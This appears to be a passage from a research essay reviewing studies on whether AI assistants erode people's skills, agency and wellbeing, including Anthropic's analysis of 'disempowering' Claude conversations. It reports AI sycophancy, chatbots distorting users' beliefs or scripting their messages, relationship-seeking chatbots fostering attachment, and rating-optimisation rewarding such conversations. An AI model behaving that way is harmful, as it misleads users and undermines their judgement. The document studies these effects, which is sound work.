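Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no loss of understanding in an experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults. Participants spent about 20 minutes working out what had gone wrong in an imaginary business and writing to their boss about it, with or without GPT-4.1. They then answered questions about the case without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated did slightly better. But the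 questions tested only what people had understood about one case, so they couldn't show whether someone could solve a different problem alone.

An older trial used AI only to write the teaching material. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho, 2024), 274 people received maths problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. People learned more with ChatGPT's help than with none, and not significantly more or less than with the tutors' help.

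The main results are easier to compare on one scale. Positive numbers mean that people who had used AI earlier did better without it than people who had not.

| Experiment | Time with AI | Later effect on unaided scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Up to 35 minutes | −0.74 |
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reading | Under 15 minutes | −0.42 |
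| The same, second fraction trial | Under 15 minutes | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chat | Four school sessions | −0.19 |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated adults | About 20 minutes | +0.17 |
| Contractor and Reyes, after a week | Up to 35 minutes | +0.27 |

The largest loss and the largest gain both came from experiments with GPT-4o, so the choice of model doesn't explain these differences. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments, and the average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, while gains were often found when it was used as a coach, such as in lessons where a teacher guided pupils' use of a chatbot.

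The most important design feature is probably whether the learner still has to work out the answer. The best evidence comes from Bastani and colleagues, because they randomly assigned pupils to two versions of the same model. However, the teachers' input may have made the hints more accurate as well as less complete. The hints also only prevented harm, since pupils who got them did no better in the exam than pupils with textbooks.

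An AI that is free to give answers can still help if people mostly ask it for explanations, as Contractor and Reyes's students did. Those who had it do the work wrote much better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. Programmers who asked for explanations generally scored at least 65% on the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to the AI scored under 40%. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because keen learners may both ask better questions and do better on tests.

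The two experiments also gave people different goals. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could, whereas Contractor and Reyes told students to learn about a subject and paid them partly for how well they did. This may partly explain why the results differed. Someone who asks a caretaker AI to sort out her insurance is more like the programmers, because she wants it done and isn't trying to learn how.

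Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people used AI without restricting it. (This is Sebastian Maier, not the Steven Maier of the helplessness experiments.) Their 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that offered guidance and gave full answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of solving a problem in the later test by about half. With that increase, someone who would otherwise solve 60% of the problems would solve about 69%.

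Offering people more points for using less help made no clear difference. This suggests participants hadn't fully realised what they were giving up, although the points may have been worth too little. The feedback also prompted people to think about how well they understood fractions, which might have improved their scores even if they had asked for as many answers.

### Companion chatbots

Researchers have also run month-long trials of AI companionship. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user, in trials with about 3,500 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. According to Zhao and colleagues, this work and a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found little change in psychological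 wellbeing.

If people can want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, continued use is poor evidence that it does them good. A caretaker AI would therefore be wrong to assume that users who return are satisfied.

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it. They randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Loneliness may therefore have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

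### From weeks to years

None of these experiments lasted more than about a month, and most of the learning trials took less than an hour. Like the lever experiments with animals, they can't show whether small losses would add up over decades or whether people would adapt. There are a few hints that effects grow. During the two-week ban, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though early adopters may differ from other users in ways unrelated to AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people answered new questions just after using AI, and their accuracy declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the participants may just have tired of the task.

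By contrast, the 2026 meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effects of AI on university students' learning didn't vary significantly with the length of the study or the version of the model. But comparing ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4, or short university studies with longer ones, is a poor guide to the effects of decades with a much more capable system.

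The assistants in these trials also responded only when asked. Some of the programmers spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions, and Shen and Tamkin think this may have helped them understand the task. They expect the loss of knowledge to be greater with AI agents, which need fewer instructions. A caretaker AI that acted before anyone asked would remove even the effort of asking. More capable AI could also teach much better, but only people who still wanted to learn would benefit.

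Each experiment also provided or removed help with a narrow set of tasks, usually ones the researchers had chosen. The results would exaggerate the harm to people who kept doing the tasks they value. They would understate the harm to people who handed over everything, because someone who stops doing one task can still get better at others.

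## Observations of people using AI in daily life

The randomised experiments were short, and researchers chose most of the tasks. Studies of everyday use can follow people for longer while they use AI for their own purposes. Several of the largest come from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and surveyed 624 of them again in September. It also had records of how much they used Claude.

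### Feeling slightly less capable

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. The survey covered life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Huxiu's press account, *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), says that respondents were about as satisfied with their lives as the general public.

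Only the capability score changed significantly over the six months. It fell by 0.09, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27, three times as much.

Anthropic also interviewed 535 users about their skills. Most (80%) said they had improved or gained a skill, while 15% said a skill had got worse. The skills that got worse included coding, writing, close reading, memory and independent thinking. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 reported a decline, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over.

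Some of the gains might disappear if the AI were taken away. According to Huxiu, 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of the descriptions of improved skills. For example, a beginner who "learned to code" by directing Claude might be unable to write a program without it.

People who had handed a skill to AI, or felt one fading, didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may count what AI can do as their own ability. If so, a caretaker AI that monitored its users' sense of capability could miss a large loss of skill. Fading skills would also probably not explain why the capability score fell.

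### What the fall can mean without a comparison group

Agreement fell most, by 0.12 points, for the statement that people were continually gaining knowledge and skills. Anthropic thinks people may have felt they were progressing more slowly. Someone who learned to build apps with Claude in the winter and was still building them in September might give a lower answer without having lost anything.

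The time of year may also matter, because many young people start a course or a job in September and feel out of their depth. A comparison group of similar people who didn't use AI would show whether non-users also felt less capable that month. But people who avoid AI may differ from users in other ways, and they might feel less capable because colleagues who use AI now work faster.

Changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the fall. This is some evidence that AI wasn't responsible, since any harm from AI should usually be greater in people who use it more. But the records covered only Claude, and some of these people presumably used other assistants too. AI models also improved between March and September, so an hour of use in September could have replaced more of a person's own work than an hour in March. Anthropic adds that using AI more may help some people and harm others,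 which would hide both effects in the average.

Only 28% of the March group answered the second survey, so those who did may not be typical. The two capability scores come from the same 624 people, so a change in who answered can't explain the fall. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote its own survey questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said the company could fairly easily have used measures psychologists had already validated.

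### Deliberate use

Anthropic also asked whether people used AI on purpose and felt in control of their use. Most said using it was a deliberate choice (86%) and that they controlled how much they used it (76%), though 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit. The more deliberate users scored higher on all four measures of wellbeing, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring these correlations shows that deliberate use accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge and 3% in life satisfaction.

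By contrast, time spent on Claude's chat service had almost no relationship with any of the four, even among the heaviest users. Heavier users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but they may also have had higher incomes.

These results fit self-determination theory, in which willing dependence is compatible with autonomy. But they don't show that using AI more deliberately would make anyone happier. Someone who knows what she wants may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and a lonely person may open a chatbot when someone else would ask a friend. Some people also give high ratings to everything. When the researchers allowed for this, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened, but the other two remained fairly clear.

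People's overall score for deliberate use didn't change significantly over the six months, but in September they agreed less that using AI was a considered choice and that they controlled how much they used it. A caretaker AI could produce the same pattern if people welcomed it at first and later used it without thinking. Two declines in a survey with many questions are only weak evidence of such a shift.

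*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey by researchers outside the AI companies, found that the 10% of its 20,847 respondents who used AI at least daily had more symptoms of depression, after adjusting for social and demographic differences. Faisal puts the increase in the risk of moderate depression at 30%. But people who are already depressed may use AI more, and when Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using it for two weeks, their mood didn't clearly improve.

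### Experienced doctors before and after AI

None of the Claude users took a skills test, but Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured lost capacity more directly, in doctors who perform colonoscopies. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies in late 2021, and afterwards their doctors used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop.

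The evidence from doctors bears more directly on the claim that people lose abilities by relying on AI than the experiments with pupils and programmers do, because the doctors already had the skill. The harm would also fall on patients, who are worse off when an adenoma goes unnoticed, even if their doctor feels as competent as ever.

But something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the earlier rate without AI. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also performed nearly twice as many examinations in the later period, and busier doctors may have missed more. A loss of skill could also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI, if the AI made up for only part of the loss.

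Three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and paid less attention without them. In that case, they might recover quickly if the AI were removed for good. Data from similar centres that didn't introduce AI in those months would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### Conversations that could distort someone's judgement

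People might lose more than skills. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of "situational disempowerment". By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

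One example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead press her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the environment when she cares more about the forest. Or she might see the facts clearly and value the forest, but submit a public comment written by the AI that misstates her position.

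Researchers can rarely see what someone believed or did after a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for disempowerment. After filtering out purely technical exchanges, they had a Claude model grade each conversation, and they checked its grading against human labels. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

| Form | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
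| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's self-diagnosis without caveats | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude tells a user what to prioritise in her relationship | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude scripts messages to a partner, which the user sends as written | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At the average rate, a person who had ten conversations a day would have about three a year with severe potential to distort her beliefs. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and almost zero in those about software development. People in a crisis or other vulnerable circumstances were more at risk.

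Conversations with severe potential to distort a person's actions are so rare that an experiment would probably miss them. If 1,000 people each had one typical conversation with Claude, there would be about an 85% chance that none of the conversations had that potential. Few experiments would reproduce the circumstances either. Some users exchanged 50 to 100 messages with Claude about a romance, asked what to say at each step and apparently sent its words unchanged. Some later expressed regret, writing things such as "it wasn't me".

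These messages suggest that the users felt harmed, but they don't show how the users would have managed without AI. A person who sends her former partner a disastrous message written by Claude might have written a worse one herself.

### When losing a skill or deferring does no harm

Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still see where she is and go where she wants. She would be disempowered only if she lost a skill she needed to perceive the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on it. Someone who could no longer tell a good argument from a bad one would be a much clearer case of disempowerment.

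Children reasonably defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it leads someone to false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions they wouldn't endorse. The researchers think harm is more likely if the person never gave informed consent or has no safeguards.

This is a sensible way to avoid counting every use of a calculator as a loss. But it also means the study could miss much of the harm that people fear from a caretaker AI. Suppose an AI told a woman the truth, understood her values perfectly and did everything for her in line with them. She wouldn't count as situationally disempowered, though she might have lost most of her abilities and achieved nothing herself.

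The definition also doesn't cover domination. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered in his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. They did measure how often users treated Claude as an authority, in some cases calling it "Master" and asking permission for basic decisions, and found severe cases in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Treating Claude this way is a sign of submission, but whether Claude dominates these users depends on what it could do if they stopped obeying, and most could presumably close the chat.

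### Why users' ratings can mislead

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. An AI trained to maximise these ratings could therefore learn to make such conversations more common, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

Users gave lower ratings than average when they appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or sent messages that weren't true to them. A system that waited to see how things turned out might therefore get different feedback from one that asked straight away. Waiting wouldn't help with distorted beliefs, because people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

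Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. People who want to be told what to do may be getting what they want, which could count in the AI's favour on a desire theory of wellbeing. Anthropic stresses that users generally took an active part rather than being passively manipulated. They asked Claude to judge or write for them, Claude did so, and they usually accepted the result.

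Moderate and severe cases became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the cause is unknown. The mix of users may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. People may also have sent fewer complaints about simple errors as models improved, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of the total.

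Later models may be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Huxiu reports that the share of women's conversations with a clearly sycophantic reply fell from 8% in the spring of 2026 to 1% in September, and the share of men's from 2.6% to 0.5%. Less sycophancy should reduce false reassurance, but an honest AI could still write every difficult message a user asked it to.

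### What people hand over and what they fear losing

Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In over half of them, people delegated a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions.

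In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. People usually adapted what it produced, and correcting misunderstandings often helped them work out what they wanted. They therefore exercised some agency, though some understood the result better than others.

The figure of one half is a share of conversations, so it doesn't measure how many of their decisions people bring to Claude. Someone might make a hundred important decisions a month and ask Claude about only two. Claude also classified the conversations, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer even when a conversation contains little evidence. Asked about users' attitudes to running, for example, it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes exercise.

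People also worry about what they might lose. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries in December 2025. Of these users, 22% worried about losing autonomy and agency, 16% about a decline in their own or other people's thinking, 12% about meaning and creativity, and 11% about dependence, isolation and other harms to wellbeing. The most common worry was unreliable answers, at 27%.

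The interviews also show the appeal of a caretaker. About 14% of interviewees mainly wanted AI to organise their lives, and one person hoped for an assistant that would identify her needs and meet them before they became a problem. Roughly a third of people's hopes were about having more time, money or mental energy for other things. Most of these people seem to want relief from chores so that they can do something else, rather than have everything done for them.

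Around half of those who mentioned a decline in thinking said they had seen it themselves. Teachers and academics were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to report this, presumably in their students. Among tradespeople, 45% had found that AI helped them learn, and only 4% had seen a decline. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people choose to learn, and do more harm where students can use it as a shortcut. Teachers also have more chances to notice a decline, since they see their students work without AI.

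These worries don't show that people are losing anything. The interviewer asked what people hoped for and then how AI might develop in ways that conflicted with those hopes, which may have encouraged them to think of a downside. But on a desire theory of wellbeing, the answers matter even if the fears prove unfounded, because they suggest that many people want to keep thinking and deciding for themselves. Another 12% complained that AI was too restricted or paternalistic, so an AI that refused to help for the user's own good would also go against what some people want.

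### A company studying its own users

Anthropic ran the wellbeing survey, and its employees led the study of disempowerment with two outside researchers. The company has a commercial interest in the results. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out this conflict of interest when commenting on the survey but said its findings matched his own observations. Anthropic also published results unfavorable to its product, including the fall in capability and the high ratings for disempowering conversations.

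Outsiders can't read the conversations to check the results. The Stanford study was part of a pilot that gave three outside groups some access. The groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic selected groups it already trusted, paid for the analysis and decided which data to share. It withheld or edited categories that covered 3% to 4% of the conversations, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards.

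To protect privacy, the outside researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations, and each study drew a new random sample. This method can show that people delegate more this year than last, but not whether those who delegated most became less able to act on their own. The wellbeing survey followed individuals, but only for six months, and it didn't test what they could do.

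## How a loss of agency could be detected

Suppose a woman rates her life 7 out of 10 just before she gets a caretaker AI, and 7 again five years later. Her life may be as good as before. Or she may have been unhappy for a while and then got used to the change, which psychologists call adaptation. In that case she no longer feels any harm, though she may have lost abilities or come to want less. Or she may feel worse than before but have lowered her standard for a 7 (rescaling), so her score doesn't show the harm she still feels.

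### When the same score means something else

Surveys may have missed a fall in life satisfaction in Ukraine. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that Ukrainians' average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when people in 2023 rated their lives of five years earlier, they gave much higher scores than Ukrainians had given in 2018. Prati and Senik infer that people had begun to use the scale differently, and that satisfaction had fallen by about two points.

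Their simplest correction assumes that the whole scale slides up or down. The corrected change in satisfaction is then

rating now − remembered rating of the past − 0.12.

When Prati and Senik surveyed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, people remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. Adding 0.12 to a remembered score corrects for this bias. If a woman with an AI caretaker rates her life a 7 today but remembers it as an 8 before she had the AI, the corrected fall is 1.12 points, from 8.12 to 7.

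The correction may go too far, because it assumes that people never adapt. It implies that Americans' satisfaction at least doubled between 1959 and 2008, which Prati and Senik don't believe. They think people probably both adapt and rescale, but they can't measure how much of each. They also found that corrected scores correlated more strongly than ordinary ones with people's own view of whether their lives had improved (up to 0.60, against 0.34). But the corrected change depends only on answers people gave at the same sitting as that view, so some correlation was almost guaranteed.

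If a caretaker AI had also changed what the woman wants, she would judge her old life by her new values, and might remember it as a 5 because she no longer saw what was good about it.

Health researchers use a similar method called the then-test, in which patients rate their earlier health again after treatment. For example, someone who got used to severe fatigue during chemotherapy may now rate her earlier tiredness lower than she did at the time. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies of such shifts in how patients judge their health. Of these, 130 found at least one shift, although only 16% of the individual tests did. Typical changes in how patients used a scale were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.10 by which loneliness fell when people gave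 up AI for two weeks.

Random assignment removes a shift in how people use a wellbeing scale only if both groups share it, so a shift caused by the AI would remain. Losing a role may well cause one. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found that unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how British people used the satisfaction scale. According to *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies, patients often compare themselves with people in worse health, or lower their expectations to avoid disappointment. People whose AI does everything for them might adjust in similar ways.

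People's behaviour can partly show whether they have stretched the scale they use to rate their wellbeing. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* argues that if they have, their scores should become worse at predicting big life decisions. Among users of a caretaker AI, however, the scores could also become worse predictors because the users had stopped making big decisions.

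### Feeling in control without being in control

Asking people whether they feel in control is no more reliable. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. When the computer ignored their mistaken key presses, fewer of their commands took effect, but they did better at the task and felt more in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites research in which people's sense of control rose with their performance even when they knew that outside factors were largely responsible for it.

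*The Illusion of Control* describes experiments in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, who chose between equivalent options such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Having a choice rarely made them feel more likely to get a good result unless it actually improved their chances. So a caretaker AI probably couldn't create a false sense of control just by offering five equally good dinners, though quietly correcting its user's mistakes might work better.

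Researchers can measure people's sense of control without asking them about it. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they feel that they caused the result. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes a study in which a computer helped people to point a mouse at a target, and a tone followed each click. People still perceived the gap as shorter when the help was mild, but this effect weakened significantly when the help was medium or high. The method deals with actions that last about a second, so it couldn't show whether a woman or her AI had planned her career.

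Mitelut and colleagues suggest testing how well an AI can predict a person's choices, with accuracy above 30% as an example threshold. That figure means little without the number of options, since guessing between two is right half the time. A woman who orders the same coffee every day is also predictable, but she is no less free. A better test would be to change what she asks for and see whether the result changes too. Researchers could also give half of an AI's users working settings and the other half settings that do nothing. If both groups were equally satisfied, satisfaction would not show whether users had control.

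### What animals choose and work for

Animals can't report how they feel, so welfare scientists have had to find other ways to tell. Watching them is often not enough. *Judgment Bias Responses in Domestic Dog Puppies at 60 Days of Age* explains that spontaneous behaviour mainly shows how strong a feeling is and may not show whether it is pleasant.

In a preference test, an animal chooses between two or more things, such as a bare pen and one with straw. Wolfensohn and colleagues say researchers should also find out how strong the preference is and whether it changes with the surroundings. An animal can only rank the options it has, and it may choose something that harms it later. Its past can also affect its preference, as with the voles that preferred the barren cages where they could pace.

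The human equivalent would be to let people live both with and without an AI, then choose between the two. Zhao and colleagues came close, because their participants could use AI as they liked after the two-week ban. Apparently nobody has offered this choice to people who have relied on an AI for years and might have forgotten what they used to enjoy about doing things themselves.

Demand tests measure how hard an animal will work for something. Researchers make it press a lever more times or push a heavier door until it gives up. But an animal can work hard for something that does it no good. *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink* (Meagher and Mason, 2012) points out that barren housing can make rats work harder for amphetamine.

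Economists use money to measure how much people value making their own decisions. Players in the delegation game put a premium of about 17% on keeping a decision, but they had not been living with a system that made their decisions for them. High demand for an AI among long-term users would be ambiguous, because a user might pay a lot to keep hers either because it makes her life better or because she can no longer manage without it. The amount she would pay to take a task back would be more informative, but nobody seems to have measured that.

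### Tests of optimism

Judgement-bias tests measure whether an animal expects good or bad things to happen. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* describes the first, by Harding and colleagues:

1. Rats learned to press a lever for a reward when they heard one tone.
2. They learned not to press it when they heard another, because pressing then brought a burst of white noise.
3. The researchers played a new tone between the two.

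Rats that pressed the lever at the new tone seemed to expect the reward. Rats from unpredictable cages behaved more pessimistically.

Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, combined studies of mood-altering drugs and found that the drugs shift the test's results. Drugs that cause anxiety or depression had larger effects than drugs that relieve them, so the test may be better at detecting a decline than an improvement. *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias* cites a second meta-analysis, on changes other than drugs, that also supported the test but found that effects varied widely between studies. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* offers an explanation that doesn't require optimism, in which the animal's pattern of responses shifts along the range of tones.

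The idea came from research on people. *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice* notes that people who report negative emotions judge ambiguous and future events more pessimistically than happier people do. Psychologists could give AI users the same kind of test, though none seem to have done so. But a caretaker AI would make some optimism accurate. For example, a letter from the tax office is less alarming if an AI will deal with it. The test should therefore use events that the AI can't influence, such as a friend's silence after an argument.

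### Boredom, idleness and variety

An inactive animal may be bored, apathetic or unable to feel pleasure. Meagher and Mason reasoned that each state should produce a different pattern of interest in new things:

| State | Unpleasant things | Neutral things | Rewarding things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy | Low | Low | Low |
| Loss of pleasure | Normal | Low | Low |
| Boredom | High | High | High |

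Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, presented 29 mink with ten stimuli, including puffs of air, a scented candle and a moving toothbrush. Mink from barren cages approached the stimuli sooner than mink from enriched cages, and spent longer in contact with them overall. This fits boredom and counts against apathy and loss of pleasure. Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017), in *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, repeated the test with 20 males. The mink from barren cages again spent longer in contact, but they didn't approach sooner or eat more treats.

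The boredom seems to pass quickly. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021), in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, moved half of another 30 mink to enriched cages. About six days later, the mink that had moved spent less time in contact with new things.

Psychologists usually measure people's boredom by asking them about it, as in the experiments on motivation with ChatGPT. A test like the one for mink would instead offer people unfamiliar and even mildly unpleasant activities and count how many they tried. Apparently nobody has done this with AI users. The test would also detect a lack of stimulation rather than a lack of agency, so people whose AI caretaker supplied endless entertainment could pass it even if they had lost their agency.

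Waking inactivity seems easier to measure, but it hasn't proved a reliable sign of boredom in mink. In the first study, mink that spent more time lying still with their eyes open tended to show more interest in new things, and the second study partly confirmed this. Polanco and colleagues then found that lying awake increased after mink moved to better cages, and the link with interest disappeared when they pooled the data on all 79 mink. A smartwatch could record how long a person spends awake and still, but this seems even less likely to indicate boredom in people, who may be reading, resting or in despair. Pacing is also a poor substitute, since its absence doesn't show that an animal is well.

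Zoo staff also look at the range of an animal's behaviour. One way to summarise variety is the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of time that goes on activity i. Raising e to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally common activities. Someone who divides her time equally between eight activities scores 8. If she then spends half her time watching television and divides the rest equally between the other seven, she scores about 5.3.

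A high score for variety of behaviour isn't always good, because pacing counts as one more behaviour, and a novelist absorbed in her book would score worse than someone who drifts between hobbies. Time diaries are the obvious way to measure variety in people. Researchers in Marienthal studied how unemployed people spent their days in the 1930s, but there seems to be no comparable long-term study of people with AI assistants. Such a study should also record who started each activity, because an AI could arrange a varied schedule without the person choosing any of it.

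### A practical set of measures

*Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes* (Neufuss, Pullen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measures of what a zoo provides from measures of how its animals respond. Zoos often rely on the first kind because it is quick, although the second reflects welfare more accurately. An AI company that counted its product's settings and off switches would likewise be measuring what it provides rather than how users respond. Finding out how users have been affected requires several measures, since any one can mislead by itself.

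The most direct test is how well a person performs without the AI. Before starting to use it, she could list the abilities she wants to keep, then test them without help every six months. The tasks should vary, or practice at the test could hide a decline. Researchers should record both her first attempt and her score after a few days of practice, because a quick recovery means she was only out of practice.

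A withdrawal test also shows how a person feels without the AI. Researchers should choose at random who goes without it and when, since people who volunteer to stop may already be unhappy with it. *A Controlled Study of Interventions for Self-Control on Facebook* describes a similar trial in which 580 people deactivated their accounts for four weeks. They spent more time with friends and family, watched more television and reported higher wellbeing than 1,081 others did.

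The test should last at least two or three weeks so that any early boredom or frustration can pass. Removing help can do harm, as it may have done to the retirement-home residents who lost control over their visits. Participants should be able to end the test early, and nobody should withdraw help that protects a person's health.

Researchers can easily record how often people override or decline the AI's help, but the rate is hard to interpret because someone who accepts 98% of its suggestions may be judging them well or not reading them. To find out which, researchers could, with the person's consent, mix in 20 harmless but clearly bad suggestions. Someone who rejects 18 of them is still paying attention, while someone who rejects only two is probably approving suggestions without evaluating them.

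Questionnaires can measure autonomy, competence and relatedness, as Zhao and colleagues did. Rault, Hintze and colleagues note in *Positive Welfare and the Like* (2020) that studies of *eudaimonia*, a deeper satisfaction with life than pleasure, still rely on what people report. Rescaling, in which people change what they mean by a given score, can therefore affect these questionnaires too. Asking people how competent they felt a year ago would give some idea of how large this effect is.

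### What each pattern would mean

The results would bear on the four claims in different ways:

| Claim | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt harm | People feel better without the AI, and the improvement outlasts the first few weeks | People feel no better without it, even after correction for rescaling |
| Lost capacity | Unaided scores fall compared with those of similar people without the AI, and a little practice doesn't restore them | People can still do the things they wanted to stay able to do, or recover within days |
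| Agency as an ingredient | None, though a fall in self-directed projects among contented users would show what is at stake | None, though users who start and finish demanding projects would still have this good |
| Domination | People who try to overrule or leave the system fail, or lose access to things they need | People can overrule or leave it at little cost |

Researchers could test for domination by asking a random sample of users to switch to another system, or to insist on something that the AI advises against. They couldn't detect it from records of how often people use an off switch, because an unused switch may or may not work.

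The case that a caretaker AI degrades wellbeing would be much weaker if people who had relied on one for several years felt as well as others, coped when it was unavailable, and spent the time it saved on difficult things of their own. It would also be weaker if they lost only skills they had been glad to give up. If they felt worse after losing access to the AI and never recovered, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have become dependent or the AI might have been doing them a lot of good. Their wellbeing scores from before they had the AI would help distinguish these explanations.

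### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require large trials. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection.

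| Effect (standard deviations) | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Loss of learning among programmers who used AI | About 30 |
| 0.18 | Gain in competence two weeks after the AI ban | About 500 |
| 0.10 | Fall in loneliness during the ban | 1,600 |

Zhao and colleagues had only about 300 people in each group but could detect an effect of 0.10, presumably because they adjusted for each person's earlier answers, which removes much of the variation between people. A correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later scores would reduce the number of people needed by 64%, from 1,600 to about 580.

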